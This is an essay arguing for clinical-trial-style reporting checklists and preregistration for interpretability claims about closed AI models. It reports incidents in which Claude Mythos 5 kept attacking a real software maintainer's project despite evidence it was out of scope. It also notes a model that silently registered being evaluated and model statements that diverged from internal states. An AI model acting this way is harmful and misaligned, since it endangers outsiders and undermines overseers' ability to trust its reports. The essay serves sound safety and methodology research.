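# Minimum disclosure checklists for interpretability claims about closed AI models

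## What readers of closed-model interpretability papers can and cannot check

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through dozens of layers, and then predicts the next word. Interpretability is the study of what the numbers in between stand for and what they do. Much of the best-known work comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a good part of it concerns their own commercial models. These models are mostly closed, which means the company keeps the weights (the billions of numbers learned in training) private, so only the developer can inspect the internals freely.

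An interpretability claim is a statement about what a model represents or computes internally. Anyone with an account can test whether a closed model refuses to write malware, but testing whether its middle layers detect malware, and whether that detection causes the refusal, requires access to the model's internals. Readers outside the company therefore depend on what the paper reports. Medicine addresses this kind of dependence with reporting checklists, which list the facts a paper must state. A checklist tests how complete the reporting is, not whether the finding is true.

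### From activations to a claim

Suppose a company wants to know whether its email assistant detects that a message is a scam before drafting a reply. This hypothetical example follows the usual steps.

The researchers feed in emails and record the model's activations, the numbers that appear at a chosen layer as the model processes each word. One activation might be a list of 4,000 numbers, and a single number in it rarely means anything to a human reader. So the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. In symbols, an activation x becomes

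x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature on the word in question, and b is a constant. The dictionary might hold 100,000 directions, of which perhaps fifty have a strength above zero at any one time. The two sides never match exactly, and anyone who studies only the features will miss whatever the sum leaves out.

A method that takes less work is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations at one layer. The researchers label a thousand emails as scam or genuine, then fit weights w and a constant c so that w·x + c is positive for the scams, where x is the vector of activations. A probe that works shows that the information is present at that layer, though the model may not use it.

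To name feature 41,207, the researchers look up the emails on which it is strongest, find fake invoices and lottery wins, and label it "scam". Then they run an intervention, which means they change an internal activation and measure what happens to the model's behaviour. Here they set the feature's strength to zero and check whether the assistant stops warning the user. If the warning disappears, but remains when they instead remove other features of similar strength, they have some evidence that the "scam" feature causes the warning.

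A feature's label is weak evidence of what the feature does, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) show. The researchers asked a model the colour of grass and found two features that both responded to the word "green", with similar top examples and similar associated output words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect on the answer. The second feature did matter when the question was about the hexadecimal code for green. The team then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank which member of each group would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 from the top examples alone, barely better than chance, and 0.355 when given the usual descriptors and information about which later features each candidate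 feeds into. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

### What closed weights take away

If the email assistant were an open model, a sceptical reader could download it, rerun the published emails and test her own, such as scams in Portuguese or genuine invoices full of spelling mistakes. If feature 41,207 responded to the spelling mistakes, "scam" would be the wrong name for it. She could also add a random vector of the same length to the activations and see whether the warning disappears anyway. She could retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, or run the whole procedure on a network with randomised weights, a control that some interpretability methods have failed.

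Most of these checks correspond to known failures. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists several, with a remedy for each. It recommends using random or full slices of the data and reporting negative cases to avoid hand-picked examples, running null baselines where sanity checks are missing, and using interventions where the evidence is purely correlational. It also describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave credible but contradictory accounts of one mechanism in a neural network. A third group later showed that each was partly right and that differences in method had made the results incomparable. This dispute shows the value of open access. The networks were small ones that any competent researcher can train, so the third group could study them without anyone's permission.

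Readers of a paper about a closed model can still query the product, check the paper's arithmetic and check whether its text and figures agree. Sometimes they can also try the method on another model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that translates activations into readable sentences. The team released the training code and trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can test whether the tool works on those models. The paper also reports findings from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, including cases in which the model internally registered that it was being evaluated but did not say so. The team corroborated these findings with other methods, but outsiders cannot reproduce them, and success on an open model is only indirect evidence about Claude.

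Outsiders with special access can check more, though mostly about behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the full transcripts and the model's complete written reasoning. They edited the model's running summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and then resumed the task in simulation. After about four edits, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every observed sample. When the investigators also added a section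 headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

That is strong evidence about what Mythos 5 does, and few readers could have gathered it, since the institute could read the model's raw reasoning and had its safety classifiers switched off. Yet these measurements come from text and actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's answers differed from its conduct because alignment training may have generalised differently to the two situations, but they say that testing this would require detailed information about the training process.

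### Reporting, soundness and verification

People who ask for more transparency in interpretability may want complete reporting, a sound method, or independent verification, and a paper can have one without the others. Reporting is complete when the paper contains the facts a reader needs to judge the experiment. A method is sound when the experiment, as the researchers ran it, can support the claim. Verification is independent when somebody outside the company, with enough access, has repeated the work or examined the raw material.

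A company could fully describe a study that had no control condition, which would be a poor method, completely reported. It could also run excellent controls and leave them out of the paper for lack of space. Even when a study is well designed and fully described, readers have to trust the company's account until someone else has looked inside the model.

Soundness often turns on choices that look like housekeeping. In activation patching, a common kind of intervention, researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt, restore the activation of one component from a clean prompt, and compute

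Δ = F(patched run) − F(corrupted run)

where F is some measure of performance. A large Δ suggests that the component matters. But as Lan and colleagues point out, the way one corrupts the prompt can push activations outside their normal range and produce a spurious Δ, and switching F from the model's raw output scores to probabilities can reverse the ranking of components. A paper may state both choices precisely and still have chosen badly.

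A checklist can make reporting complete. It helps with soundness only indirectly, since readers can discount a claim if they learn that nobody tested a random direction for comparison. It cannot verify a result and can only make authors state whether any outsider checked it, and with what access. Lan and colleagues, who want common guidelines for the field, warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

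The question about access matters because "external review" can mean very different things. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states at the top that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and that it redacted nothing. Because of this exemplary disclosure, readers can see that the review could test the report's reasoning but not the underlying measurements. METR's investigation of a separate set of cybersecurity incidents comes much closer to verification because, as Anthropic described the terms in September 2026, the investigators get wide-ranging access to transcripts and employees may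 share confidential information with them.

### A hundred prompts and ten good stories

Selective reporting is the problem a checklist is best suited to fix. Suppose researchers try their intervention on 100 scam emails, and in ten cases the assistant drops its warning and writes a trusting reply. If the paper prints those ten, with diagrams, but omits the number of attempts, readers can't tell that the intervention failed on the other 90.

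If a paper prints ten genuine successes from 100 attempts, a reader who assumes those ten were the only attempts would estimate a 100% success rate, with a 95% interval from about 72% upwards. The observed rate across all 100 attempts is 10%, with an interval of roughly 5% to 17%.

The problem is worse if the effect is not real. Suppose that any disturbance of that size, in any direction, removes the warning one time in ten. Ten successes in ten attempts would then happen by chance once in ten billion times, while at least ten successes in a hundred attempts would happen about 55% of the time. The paper doesn't report the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether the same ten stories are overwhelming evidence for the named feature or no evidence at all.

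Research on counterfactual explanations suggests that a careful reader could not detect the selection from the examples themselves. These explanations tell a person what change to an input would have changed an automated decision, e.g. how much more income would have secured a loan. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that hand-picked explanations fall well within the normal range on standard quality measures, often near its centre, because ordinary variation between random seeds is larger than the effect of the picking. Selection can even improve the scores. The paper recommends reducing the hidden choices beforehand, since auditors can rarely spot them afterwards. Explanations of single decisions differ from findings about a language model's internals, but the difficulty seems likely to carry over because an outsider sees only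 the selected examples and has nothing to compare them with.

A paper can choose vivid examples as long as it also reports how common they are. Järviniemi and colleagues say in a figure caption that they cherry-picked the excerpts for clarity, and they report alongside it that explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) likewise reports that the unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of 43 runs. For its own incidents, Anthropic reported searching roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer reading, and a second pass found four incidents and no others as severe. These are counts of behaviour, but a company could give the same kind of count for features and interventions.

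### Safety claims that rest on activations

For years, incomplete interpretability papers mainly caused problems for other researchers. That is changing because companies have begun to use the methods on current safety questions. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team "have shifted substantially" over the past year, away from a long-term programme of fully understanding neural networks and towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

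One reason Lindsey gives is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it does. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that models have attacked real systems in a series of incidents. These have created a need for forensic work and for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment", and such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

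In July 2026, Anthropic described three break-ins by Claude models as closer to operational failures. A test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic retracted this account, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own statements. The new assessment instead found misalignment, in the form of biased reasoning and a willingness to continue a task when doing so could cause harm.

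That reversal is based mostly on behaviour. When the investigators reran Mythos 5 with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can read the model's reasoning and dispute Anthropic's interpretation. But the assessment also draws on the model's activations, which "weakly suggested" that in some cases its statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state. The strength of that evidence depends on how many activations the analysts examined and which tools and controls they used, which only Anthropic can disclose.

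## The clinical-trial checklist CONSORT and what it changed

A doctor who reads about a clinical trial can't rerun it, just as an outsider can't rerun an experiment on the internals of a closed model. In the early 1990s, articles about trials often left out essentials, such as how the researchers had decided which patients would get the new drug. The statistician Douglas Altman wrote in 1996 that "readers should not have to infer what was probably done." That year, David Moher and Drummond Rennie organised the first version of CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. It lists what every report of a randomised trial (one that assigns treatments by chance) should include, and it has a diagram for showing what happened to the participants.

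### How the list came about

CONSORT grew out of two earlier proposals. One of them, SORT, prescribed a rigid format for articles and failed in a pilot with an editor and authors (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010, *CONSORT 2010 statement*). CONSORT therefore lets authors report the checklist items anywhere in the article.

The CONSORT Group revised the checklist in 2001, 2010 and 2025. For the 2010 version, members drew on a database of more than 700 studies and kept only the items they judged fundamental. They left out ethics board approval, for example, because funders already enforce it. They also split items that combined several facts. One item in the 2001 version covered both which patients were eligible and where the researchers collected the data, so an author who reported only the eligibility rules could still enter a page number for that item and appear to comply.

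In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the latest revision of the checklist. They first searched the literature broadly for criticisms and suggested changes, a process called a scoping review, and added recommendations from the people behind several specialised versions of CONSORT. They then put the possible changes to a Delphi survey, in which participants rate proposals over several rounds. It had 317 respondents in the first round, 303 in the second and 290 in the third. Most were statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists, and only 17 were patient representatives.

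Thirty experts discussed the results at a two-day online meeting in March 2023. They held anonymous polls where opinions differed but set no threshold for agreement, so the final list reflects expert judgement as well as evidence. It has 30 items, several with sub-items. Compared with the 2010 version, the group added seven items, rewrote three, deleted one and created a section on open science.

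### What authors have to disclose

Several of the 30 items deal with problems that also arise in interpretability. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guide, gives the reasons for each item.

Before a trial starts, the researchers write a protocol that names the primary outcome, the result by which they will mainly judge the treatment. In the article, they have to define each outcome in four parts. For a blood-pressure drug, these might be the measurement (systolic pressure), how they express it (change from the start of the trial), how they combine it across patients (the average) and the time point (twelve weeks). If they leave any part open, they can later choose whichever option makes the drug look best.

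Researchers may change the plan, but they must report important changes and give the reason. The guide quotes a trial whose primary outcome was death from any cause. During the trial, the monitoring board saw that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial would be too small to give an answer. The steering committee added a second primary outcome, which also counted hospital admissions for cardiovascular disease. The board had looked at the overall death rate without knowing which group was which, so nobody could have picked the new outcome because it favoured the treatment. Readers can only know this if the article says when and why the outcome changed. Many articles don't mention such changes, which is one argument for registering trials publicly in advance.

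Authors must also state how many participants they included in each analysis, and give the size of the effect with its uncertainty. The guide's example compares early with delayed treatment of newborn babies. Of 1,344 babies treated early, 429 (31.9%) died or still needed oxygen at the date on which they should have been born, compared with 514 of 1,346 (38.2%) in the other group. The result can be expressed as a ratio or as a difference:

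risk ratio = 31.9 / 38.2 ≈ 0.84 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93)

risk difference = 31.9 − 38.2 = −6.3 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to −2.7)

CONSORT requires trial reports to give both absolute and relative effects because people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the ratio. Readers can make the same mistake with a claim that amplifying a feature "triples" some behaviour in a language model, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% of responses or from 30% to 90%.

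CONSORT's items on harms require authors to report all harms or unintended events in each group. Hopewell and colleagues strongly discourage using any threshold to decide which ones to mention. They cite a reanalysis of patient-level data from six trials of the drug gabapentin that found important harms missing from the published reports. Intervening on a language model can also have side effects. Suppressing a feature might remove a scam warning and also make the assistant worse at reading invoices, and a paper that measures only the warning would miss the effect on invoices.

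The 2025 version also has new items on data sharing and on the authors' conflicts of interest. Authors who can't share their data should say why. In trials the usual reason is patient confidentiality, and for a closed model it would be commercial secrecy or security. To support the conflicts item, the guide cites a study of 190 trials in which the odds of a positive result were about three times as high when authors had financial ties (odds ratio 3.23, 95% interval 1.7 to 6.1). Adjusting for who paid for the trial hardly changed this. The association doesn't prove that the ties biased the results, since companies may back the more promising drugs, but it gives readers a reason to want to know about them. Such ties are common in research on closed models, because the researchers usually work for the company that sells the model.

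### Counting everyone who entered and everyone who left

The CONSORT flow diagram shows how many participants entered each stage of a trial, how many left and why. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) provide a convenient example in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*. They tested whether expert checking makes trial reports more complete, so their "participants" were manuscripts submitted to the journal *BMJ Open*. Written out as a table, their diagram looks like this:

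| Stage | Manuscripts | Left out at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 62 | 38 (editors rejected 34 without peer review; 4 arrived without a CONSORT checklist) |
| Randomised | 24 (12 to expert checking, 12 to ordinary review) | None |
| Revised by their authors | 18 (9 and 9) | 6 (editors rejected 3 from each group after peer review) |
| Main analysis | 24 (12 and 12) | None, with estimated scores for the 6 rejected manuscripts |

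Before peer review, the six rejected manuscripts adequately reported an average of 2.68 of the eight items that the researchers assessed, compared with 5.23 for the other 18. Anyone who saw only the 18 would have got too favourable an impression of what authors submit. Readers can see this kind of loss in the diagram, and can also see that a quarter of the scores in the main analysis are estimates.

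Researchers can report the same counts for prompts. In the scam-email example, they might collect 140 emails and exclude 40 because the assistant gave no warning, which left nothing to remove. They run the intervention on the remaining 100, the warning disappears in ten, and they print four of those ten in the paper. With these numbers and the reason for the exclusion, a reader can work out the success rate and ask how the researchers chose the four. A similar count for features would show how many of the 100,000 in the dictionary the team examined before choosing number 41,207.

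Hopewell and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes don't know the number at the top of a trial's diagram, the count of everyone considered for enrolment. They regard it as less important than the later counts because it affects only how far the result generalises. In interpretability, the equivalent number is how many features a team tried, and it often matters more because it bears directly on whether the effect is real.

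### Whether reporting improved

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) summarise the largest body of evidence in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, a short version of a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. They found 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. In their main comparison, reporting was more complete on 25 of 27 measures in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in journals that did not. The measures were the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four sub-items on blinding and a total score.

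Only five of those 25 differences were statistically significant at the reviewers' chosen 1% level. One was in the reporting of allocation concealment, the steps that keep staff from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Articles in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe these steps adequately (99% confidence interval 25% to 161%). The count of 25 out of 27 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures overlap and many come from the same articles.

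None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may already have more careful editors, and reporting may have been improving over time for other reasons. Three of the review's five authors also led the development of CONSORT, which they disclose. On the other hand, endorsement was a weak treatment, because a journal counted as an endorser even if it only recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors. The reviewers could not find out which journals checked that authors had complied. The review suggests that endorsement helps a little, but it can't prove causation, as CONSORT's developers acknowledge.

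*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised trial of the checklist itself, run with 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. Authors revising a manuscript registered on a website, which randomly gave them either a checklist tailored to their type of trial and a tool for drawing the flow diagram, or the diagram tool alone. The site told the checklist group to report every item and send the completed list to the editor.

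The tailored checklist made little difference. The revised manuscripts reported 51% of the most important items in the checklist group and 47% in the other group, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 10). The researchers had designed the trial to detect an improvement of 15 points, which the interval excludes. They could analyse only 197 of the 324 randomised manuscripts, mainly because many of the others were not reports of randomised trials, even though the instructions to journals had restricted the study to such reports. The researchers suggest that the revision stage may be too late to introduce a checklist, and that the tailored list may have been too long and gave no advice on how to satisfy each item.

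Authors may also fill in a checklist without doing what it says. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 published trials from three journals that require a completed checklist and post it online. Six of the trials needed a specialised version of CONSORT, but none of their authors had used one. For the other six, the researchers compared the checklist with the article on six core items and found full agreement in only one trial. In one article, the authors had ticked the item on allocation concealment but wrote only that somebody picked a card "blindly" for each participant, which doesn't explain how they kept the assignment hidden. The sample is small, but Blanco and colleagues plausibly suggest that a completed form may falsely reassure editors.

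The *BMJ Open* trial tested the effect of checking manuscripts against their CONSORT checklists. All 24 manuscripts came with a completed checklist, yet before peer review they adequately reported an average of only 4.6 of the eight core items. For the 12 manuscripts in the checking group, a PhD student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years used the authors' checklist to look up each item in the text. He then wrote specific requests, with examples of good reporting, which the editor sent to the authors with the peer reviews. One request was to state exactly who was blinded instead of just calling the trial double-blind.

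Two senior researchers scored the manuscripts without knowing which had received the extra check. The checking group averaged 7.01 out of eight items and the comparison group 5.68. After adjustment for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58). Six of the nine revised manuscripts in the checking group reached the maximum score. Only one manuscript in the comparison group had the maximum, and it had that score at the start. The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript.

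The result is encouraging but fragile, since the trial was small and covered a single journal. Blanco and colleagues also estimated the six missing scores in an unusual way. They treated rejecting a badly reported paper as a kind of editorial success and gave each rejected manuscript eight minus its starting score, so a paper that had reported two items counted as having reported six. Without those six manuscripts, the difference between the groups grows to 1.75. It shrinks to 0.03 if we assume that the three rejected manuscripts in the checking group would not have improved and the three in the comparison group would have reached the maximum score. That assumption is far-fetched, because none of the nine revised manuscripts in the comparison group reached the maximum.

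Other experiments that Blanco and colleagues discuss had roughly similar results. A trial of requiring authors to submit a checklist showed no improvement, and neither did a trial of suggesting that peer reviewers consult reporting guidelines. An extra review by a statistician, who compared the paper with the guidelines, helped slightly. A program that prompts authors for each item as they write produced a moderate improvement without a checker. These studies used different guidelines in different settings, so it would be unsafe to rank the methods. Together, they suggest that giving authors a checklist does little by itself, and that reporting improves more when a knowledgeable person compares the text with the list and asks for what is missing.

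### Publishing without an editor

The main obstacle to copying CONSORT is that AI companies often publish interpretability research on their own websites, where no journal editor can send a paper back. Colleagues may review a paper before it goes online, but readers rarely learn what the reviewers asked for or whether they got it.

The checking would be easy to copy. The student in the *BMJ Open* trial worked from the manuscript alone, and an outsider could check a paper about a closed model the same way, without access to the weights. This might take an hour or two. All 18 groups of authors whom the *BMJ Open* editors asked for revisions returned them on time, presumably because they wanted the journal to publish their work. An outsider would have no such leverage over a company that has already posted its paper, so the company could ignore a request for revisions.

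False checklist answers are also harder to catch in interpretability research on closed models than in clinical trials. Schulz and colleagues warn that a reporting guideline might encourage some authors to describe what it suggests rather than what they did. They propose comparing the article with trial protocols, public registers and regulators' websites. Research on the internals of a closed model usually has no such outside record.

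### Why CONSORT's authors reject a quality score

Papers should not be ranked by how many CONSORT items they report, because the items show what the researchers did, not whether they should have done it. Schulz and colleagues say it is not appropriate to use the checklist to construct a "quality score", and Hopewell and colleagues repeat in the 2025 version that CONSORT is not an instrument for assessing quality.

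Some reviewers still use CONSORT to grade the quality of trials. *Systematic Review on Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Safety of Pitavastatin in Dyslipidemia*, which concerns a cholesterol drug, gave each trial 1, 0.5 or 0 for each of 25 CONSORT criteria. It is more defensible to use the checklist to describe how complete the reporting is. *The methodological reporting quality in strictly randomized controlled trials for COVID-19* found that articles on 66 trials reported an average of 16.4 of 37 items and sub-items. Many left out basic facts, and only 14 explained how the researchers had chosen the sample size. These trials cover a narrow area of medicine, but they show how much authors can still omit decades after the first CONSORT.

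Even a score for completeness has problems. In *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*, a reply to critics of her own work, Puljak (2019) concedes that nobody has validated the checklists as measuring tools and that a total gives every item equal weight. A trial therefore loses as many points for leaving the word "randomised" out of its title as for not reporting how many patients dropped out.

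*Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* (Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2020) adds that researchers score the same checklists differently, some with yes or no and others on three- or five-point scales. Deciding that an item is "not applicable" is also subjective, and it changes the score. A paper that earns six points on 12 items scores 50%, but 60% if the assessor excludes two items on which it earned nothing. Logullo and colleagues cite one good model, TRIPOD, a guideline for studies that predict diseases or their outcomes. Its developers wrote a separate evaluation form that breaks each item into yes-or-no questions with scoring instructions. For example, a paper gets no credit for describing its data source if it only cites another article.

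Logullo and colleagues also insist that a reporting guideline should reflect a group's consensus, not one person's opinion. A checklist for interpretability papers written by a single author lacks that consensus, so its totals deserve less trust than its individual marks, which readers can check against the papers.

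## Registering the analysis before seeing the results

Researchers enter their clinical trials in a public register such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Each dated entry names the outcomes they plan to measure. Under the CONSORT guidelines, authors report where they registered the trial and what they changed later, and anyone can check these details against the register. Without such a register for research on closed models, readers can rarely tell which findings the researchers predicted and which they noticed afterwards.

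### Registration, preregistration and registered reports

Trial registration mainly guards against outcome switching. Suppose a company tests whether a heart drug prevents deaths, finds that it doesn't, and writes an article about blood pressure as if that had been the question all along. A dated registry entry naming deaths as the primary outcome exposes the switch. Registration also leaves a record of trials that nobody publishes.

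Preregistration, the version that psychologists adopted, usually covers the analysis as well. Before collecting data, researchers deposit their hypotheses, exclusion rules and statistical tests on a site such as OSF or AsPredicted. This stops them from trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. If there is no real effect, a single test at the usual threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time, but with 20 independent tests the chance of at least one is

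1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

A preregistered study can still go unpublished if its results are uninteresting. Registered reports address this by having the journal peer review the question and methods before the results exist. If the journal accepts them, it commits to publishing whatever the researchers find.

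### What changed when researchers had to commit

The best-known evidence from medicine is Kaplan and Irvin (2015), *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, which examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

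Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported almost half of the trials as successes, which is not far from the old rate.

This is suggestive, but many other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin argue against some rival explanations, such as that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos (about 60% used a placebo in both periods). They concede that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new drug to add, and that their design can't show causation. Their tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so these trials were registered before publication but probably not before they started.

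Psychology shows a similar gap. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary articles and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap. Researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, so the whole gap of 52 percentage points shouldn't be attributed to the format.

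### Comparing papers with their registrations

Registration changes little if nobody compares the paper with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers. The team compared each article with a protocol from before the trial began or, if they couldn't find one, with a registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change.

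The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The team sent correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23. *The Lancet* published 80% of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs.

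Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship", since plans can turn out to be wrong. They can, but CONSORT allows authors to change outcomes if they declare the changes. Editors at *NEJM* and *JAMA* said that they lacked space for every planned outcome, although their articles included unplanned ones. The *NEJM* editors added that any interested reader could compare an article with its registration, a task that took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial.

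### Vague plans, bad studies and exploration

Some registrations are too vague to constrain anyone. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of outcomes in two registers and a protocol from the same period. Editors cited such defects as a reason to discount the registers. It would be better for the article to say that the outcomes were inadequately specified, as the team recommends. In interpretability, the plan "suppressing the feature will affect the answer" would be equally useless, because almost any result would satisfy it.

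Preregistration also can't make a bad experiment good. As the statistician Gelman (2014) put it, "If your study is crap, preregistration won't fix it."

The most important objection to preregistration in interpretability is that much of the work is exploratory. Researchers look inside a model without knowing what they will find, so a rule against unplanned findings would deprive the field of many discoveries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish, calls for testing interpretability claims against explicit alternatives, but exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. It recommends preregistering analyses as one way to help results build on each other.

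Researchers can combine exploration with registration if they label each part and test the discovery on fresh data. Chen (2026) did this in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a study of how feature descriptions are graded automatically. In one common test, a language model reads a description and several text snippets with certain words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit the description. Chen noticed that snippets on which the feature was inactive tended to have more marks, so a rule could score well by counting marks and ignoring the description.

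While exploring 500 features of GPT-2, a small open model, Chen found a counting rule with a balanced accuracy of 0.905, where guessing gives 0.5. Chen then froze the rule, preregistered a test and ran it on 500 new features. The rule scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models that had done the original grading. On 27 runs with Google's open model Gemma, the comparison was inconclusive. Chen reports this result as well, and marks every analysis chosen after seeing the data with a dagger.

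### Attempts in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried registered reports on a small scale. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, describes the version they ran at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Authors submitted a paper without results, reviewers judged the argument and experimental design, and the authors ran the experiments after acceptance. A pilot in 2020 had produced 23 papers on subjects such as object detection and video generation, according to PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. *Reproducibility* (2025) observes that AI venues do not require preregistration and argues that they should, though the practice can make projects longer and more stressful.

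The case for preregistration has become stronger as experiments have become cheaper. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls a person's estimate towards it. She varied nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for 2,430 combinations in total. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked a few of these combinations and reported robust human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

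Vaccaro argues that when experiments are cheap, it is easier to search for a result without disclosing the search. She is replying to some economists who have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. I think her argument also holds for interpretability, where a team with a trained feature dictionary can try hundreds of features in an afternoon. Her template asks for the exact model version, the verbatim prompts and the rules for excluding responses. It also asks how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, since otherwise they could explore widely and register only the version that worked. Researchers could still lie, but their false answers would be on record.

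Publishing code doesn't replace registering the analysis in advance, even if others can rerun the experiment. As Vaccaro points out, the code reproduces only the final version, not the abandoned ones. If the experiment uses a closed model's internals, outsiders can't even rerun the final version.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter rule under which researchers register the whole analysis and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because the model hasn't been released when they register, they can't have tuned their prompts to it.

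To test this, they used two tasks in which the claimed effect was absent. In one, a model had to pick which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day was lower about half the time. A setup counted as a successful "hack" if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of cases. Across 20 models and 11 setups, 72.7% of the hacks failed on the next model. In the other task, models had to identify AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, and 73.9% of the hacks failed on the next model. In the preregistered part of the study, six of the seven setups that had hacked the previous model failed on the new one.

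The food-diary figure probably makes the method look better than it is. The test used 100 pairs of days, and someone choosing by coin flip would reach the passing score of 53 about 31% of the time. A hack that succeeded by luck would therefore fail to repeat about 69% of the time, even on the same task and model. Thomas and colleagues set the passing score low to catch small shifts, and they report that the protocol still helped substantially under several stress tests.

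### Early uses in interpretability

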